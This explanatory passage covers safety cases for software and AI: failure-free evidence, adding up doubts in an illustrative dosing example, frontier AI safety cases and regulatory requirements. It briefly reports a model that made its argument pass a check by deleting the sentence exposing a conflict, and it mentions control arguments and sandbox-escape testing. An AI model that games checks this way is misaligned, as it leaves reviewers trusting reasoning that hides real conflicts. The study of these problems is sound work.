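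Littlewood and Rushby analysed software that is "possibly perfect" in a 2012 paper. Rushby later set out a related model, which he credits to Strigini and Povyakalo. Software can fail only if it contains a fault. Let *q* be the probability that it has none, and *f* the probability that faulty software fails in any one case. The chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is:

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

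The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first doesn't. With *q* at 90% and *f* at one in 1,000, the chance of handling 10,000 cases without a failure is about 90%, compared with about 0.005% if *q* is zero.

Past operation without failures adds to this confidence, because faulty software would probably have failed by now. The following table shows the chance of no failure in future cases given *n* past cases without failure, 95% confidence that the software has no faults, or both.

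| Evidence | Next *n* cases | Next 10*n* cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free operation only | 50% | 9% |
| Confidence in the absence of faults only | at least 95% | at least 95% |
| Both | at least 98.7% | at least 96.4% |

Bloomfield and Rushby give the 50%, and the other figures follow by calculation. The top row assumes that every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. The bottom row assumes the worst possible failure rate for faulty software. Even so, the combination is stronger than either kind of evidence alone. It also suits gradual deployment, since the first few months of use provide evidence for the next few.

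A large language model has no complete specification and makes mistakes, so its *q* is effectively zero, even if its past arguments passed a solver's checks. The code that calculates the dose is small and has a clear specification, so a proof can justify a high *q* for it, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. Logical methods can therefore do more for the safety case by showing that the code and the gate have no faults than by checking the model's arguments.

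### Adding up the doubts in the dosing case

The main claim depends on every link between the written argument and the patient. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a cautious way to combine such doubts, which is to add them up. This works because the probability that at least one thing goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(at least one link fails) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Suppose a solver has approved the model's argument for a dose, and ordinary software builds the order from the approved conclusion. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not measured.

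| What could go wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The formulas misstate the dosing rule or the argument | 0.2% |
| The solver is wrong, or the premises contradict one another | 0.001% |
| The kidney value is wrong or out of date | 1% |
| The rules omit something that matters for this patient | 0.5% |
| The order doesn't match the approved conclusion | 0.01% |
| The order reaches the wrong patient or does harm in some other way | 0.1% |
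| **Upper limit on the total** | **1.811%** |

This limit holds whether or not the links are independent. If they were independent, the exact figure would be 1.801%, so adding the probabilities gives almost the same result when they are small.

A perfect solver would lower the total only to 1.810%. If requiring a recent blood test cut the risk of a bad kidney value from 1% to 0.2%, the total would fall to 1.011%, which is still about 100 times too high to support a claim of one in 10,000. The rate of dangerous doses may be well below the total, because many of these errors are harmless. For instance, an outdated value of 45 doesn't affect the dose if the current value is 44. The hospital would need data on harm to claim this lower rate.

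The total also covers only the failures someone thought to list. Deleting the row about omitted rules would reduce it to 1.311% without making any patient safer. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this weakness and regard such numbers as useful for comparing arguments but as having little meaning in themselves. They also cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 other methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and found that all of them could give implausible results.

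### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), researchers applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that deploying such a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They looked at a small part of the argument with just seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the confidences or added the doubts:

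- 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95
- 7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%

Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for predictions about what attackers will do, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1%, but two arguments that rely on the same test can fail together.

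They also tried having language models act as the experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, which helps an auditor. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, just as a model can give consistent answers that are wrong.

The argument in that study was an inability argument, which is that a model can't do the harm in question. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model could do it but won't. A verified gate is direct evidence for a control argument. A solver's approval of a model's reasoning seems most relevant to trustworthiness, but it is weak evidence unless the written reasoning reflects what the model will do in other cases. Neither the gate nor the approval shows that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

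Lee and colleagues explain why ordinary safety cases fit AI poorly. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Often there is also no reliable set of right answers to test the model against. Lee and colleagues therefore allow seven kinds of evidence, including formal methods, and several kinds of argument. One kind of argument compares the system with current practice. For example, a hospital could claim that the dosing system makes no more dangerous errors than its doctors do now. This may be a realistic goal, but the hospital would have to measure both error rates, and a logical check on the model's arguments wouldn't measure either one.

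Another difficulty arises as people increasingly use AI to write safety documents. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that these documents can look coherent without anyone understanding them. They therefore assess an argument's coherence separately from whether evidence supports it. They also describe "pathological coherence", in which a safety case becomes consistent because its writers leave out awkward facts or dissenting experts. Similarly, the revised VeriCoT argument passed after the model removed the sentence that exposed a conflict.

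Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a system state what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter to the decision. Possible tests of that understanding include defending the safety case without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. The researchers worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, but they haven't yet tried the tests on real decision-makers, so nobody knows whether passing them leads to better decisions.

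OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example of epistemic doubt. A long-running model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, and staff found the failures only during limited internal use. A safety case could have argued validly from those test results and still missed the failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

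In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in each case, and the training team must respond. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run. This process is a search for defeaters that can stop a run, although the colleague and the reviewers all work for OpenAI.

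The evidence in these guidelines comes mainly from reviews of training data, attempts to break out of the model's isolated environment, and monitoring. As reported, the guidelines don't require anyone to show that a model's reasoning is logically valid. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Reuters) reported that OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage of development. Hospitals and other customers could build on such safety cases, but Barrett and colleagues noted in August that frontier developers weren't making them available for this purpose.

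### What regulators ask for

None of the main regulatory texts seems to allow logical consistency, or written reasoning that passes a solver's check, to replace measured performance. They might still allow either as supporting evidence.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. "Consistently" here means maintaining a level of performance, not avoiding contradictions. Providers must also test their systems against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance, and state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use.

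The Act sets separate obligations for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice helps developers meet them. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices align with that code and with California's law on frontier AI.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and estimate how well the system will perform on new inputs. Applicants must also show that the system is stable, for example that small changes in its input don't cause large changes in its output. The stability requirement is similar to some of the consistency checks that researchers run on language models, but it is only one of the requirements applicants must meet.

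For medical software, an international forum of regulators published guidance in 2017, which the US Food and Drug Administration adopted. It asks for evidence on three questions:

- Is the software's output meaningfully related to the patient's condition?
- Does the software turn its inputs into accurate, reliable and precise outputs?
- Does using those outputs achieve the intended purpose in the intended patients?

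Consistent answers would help to show reliability and precision, which are part of the middle question, but not accuracy or any benefit to patients.
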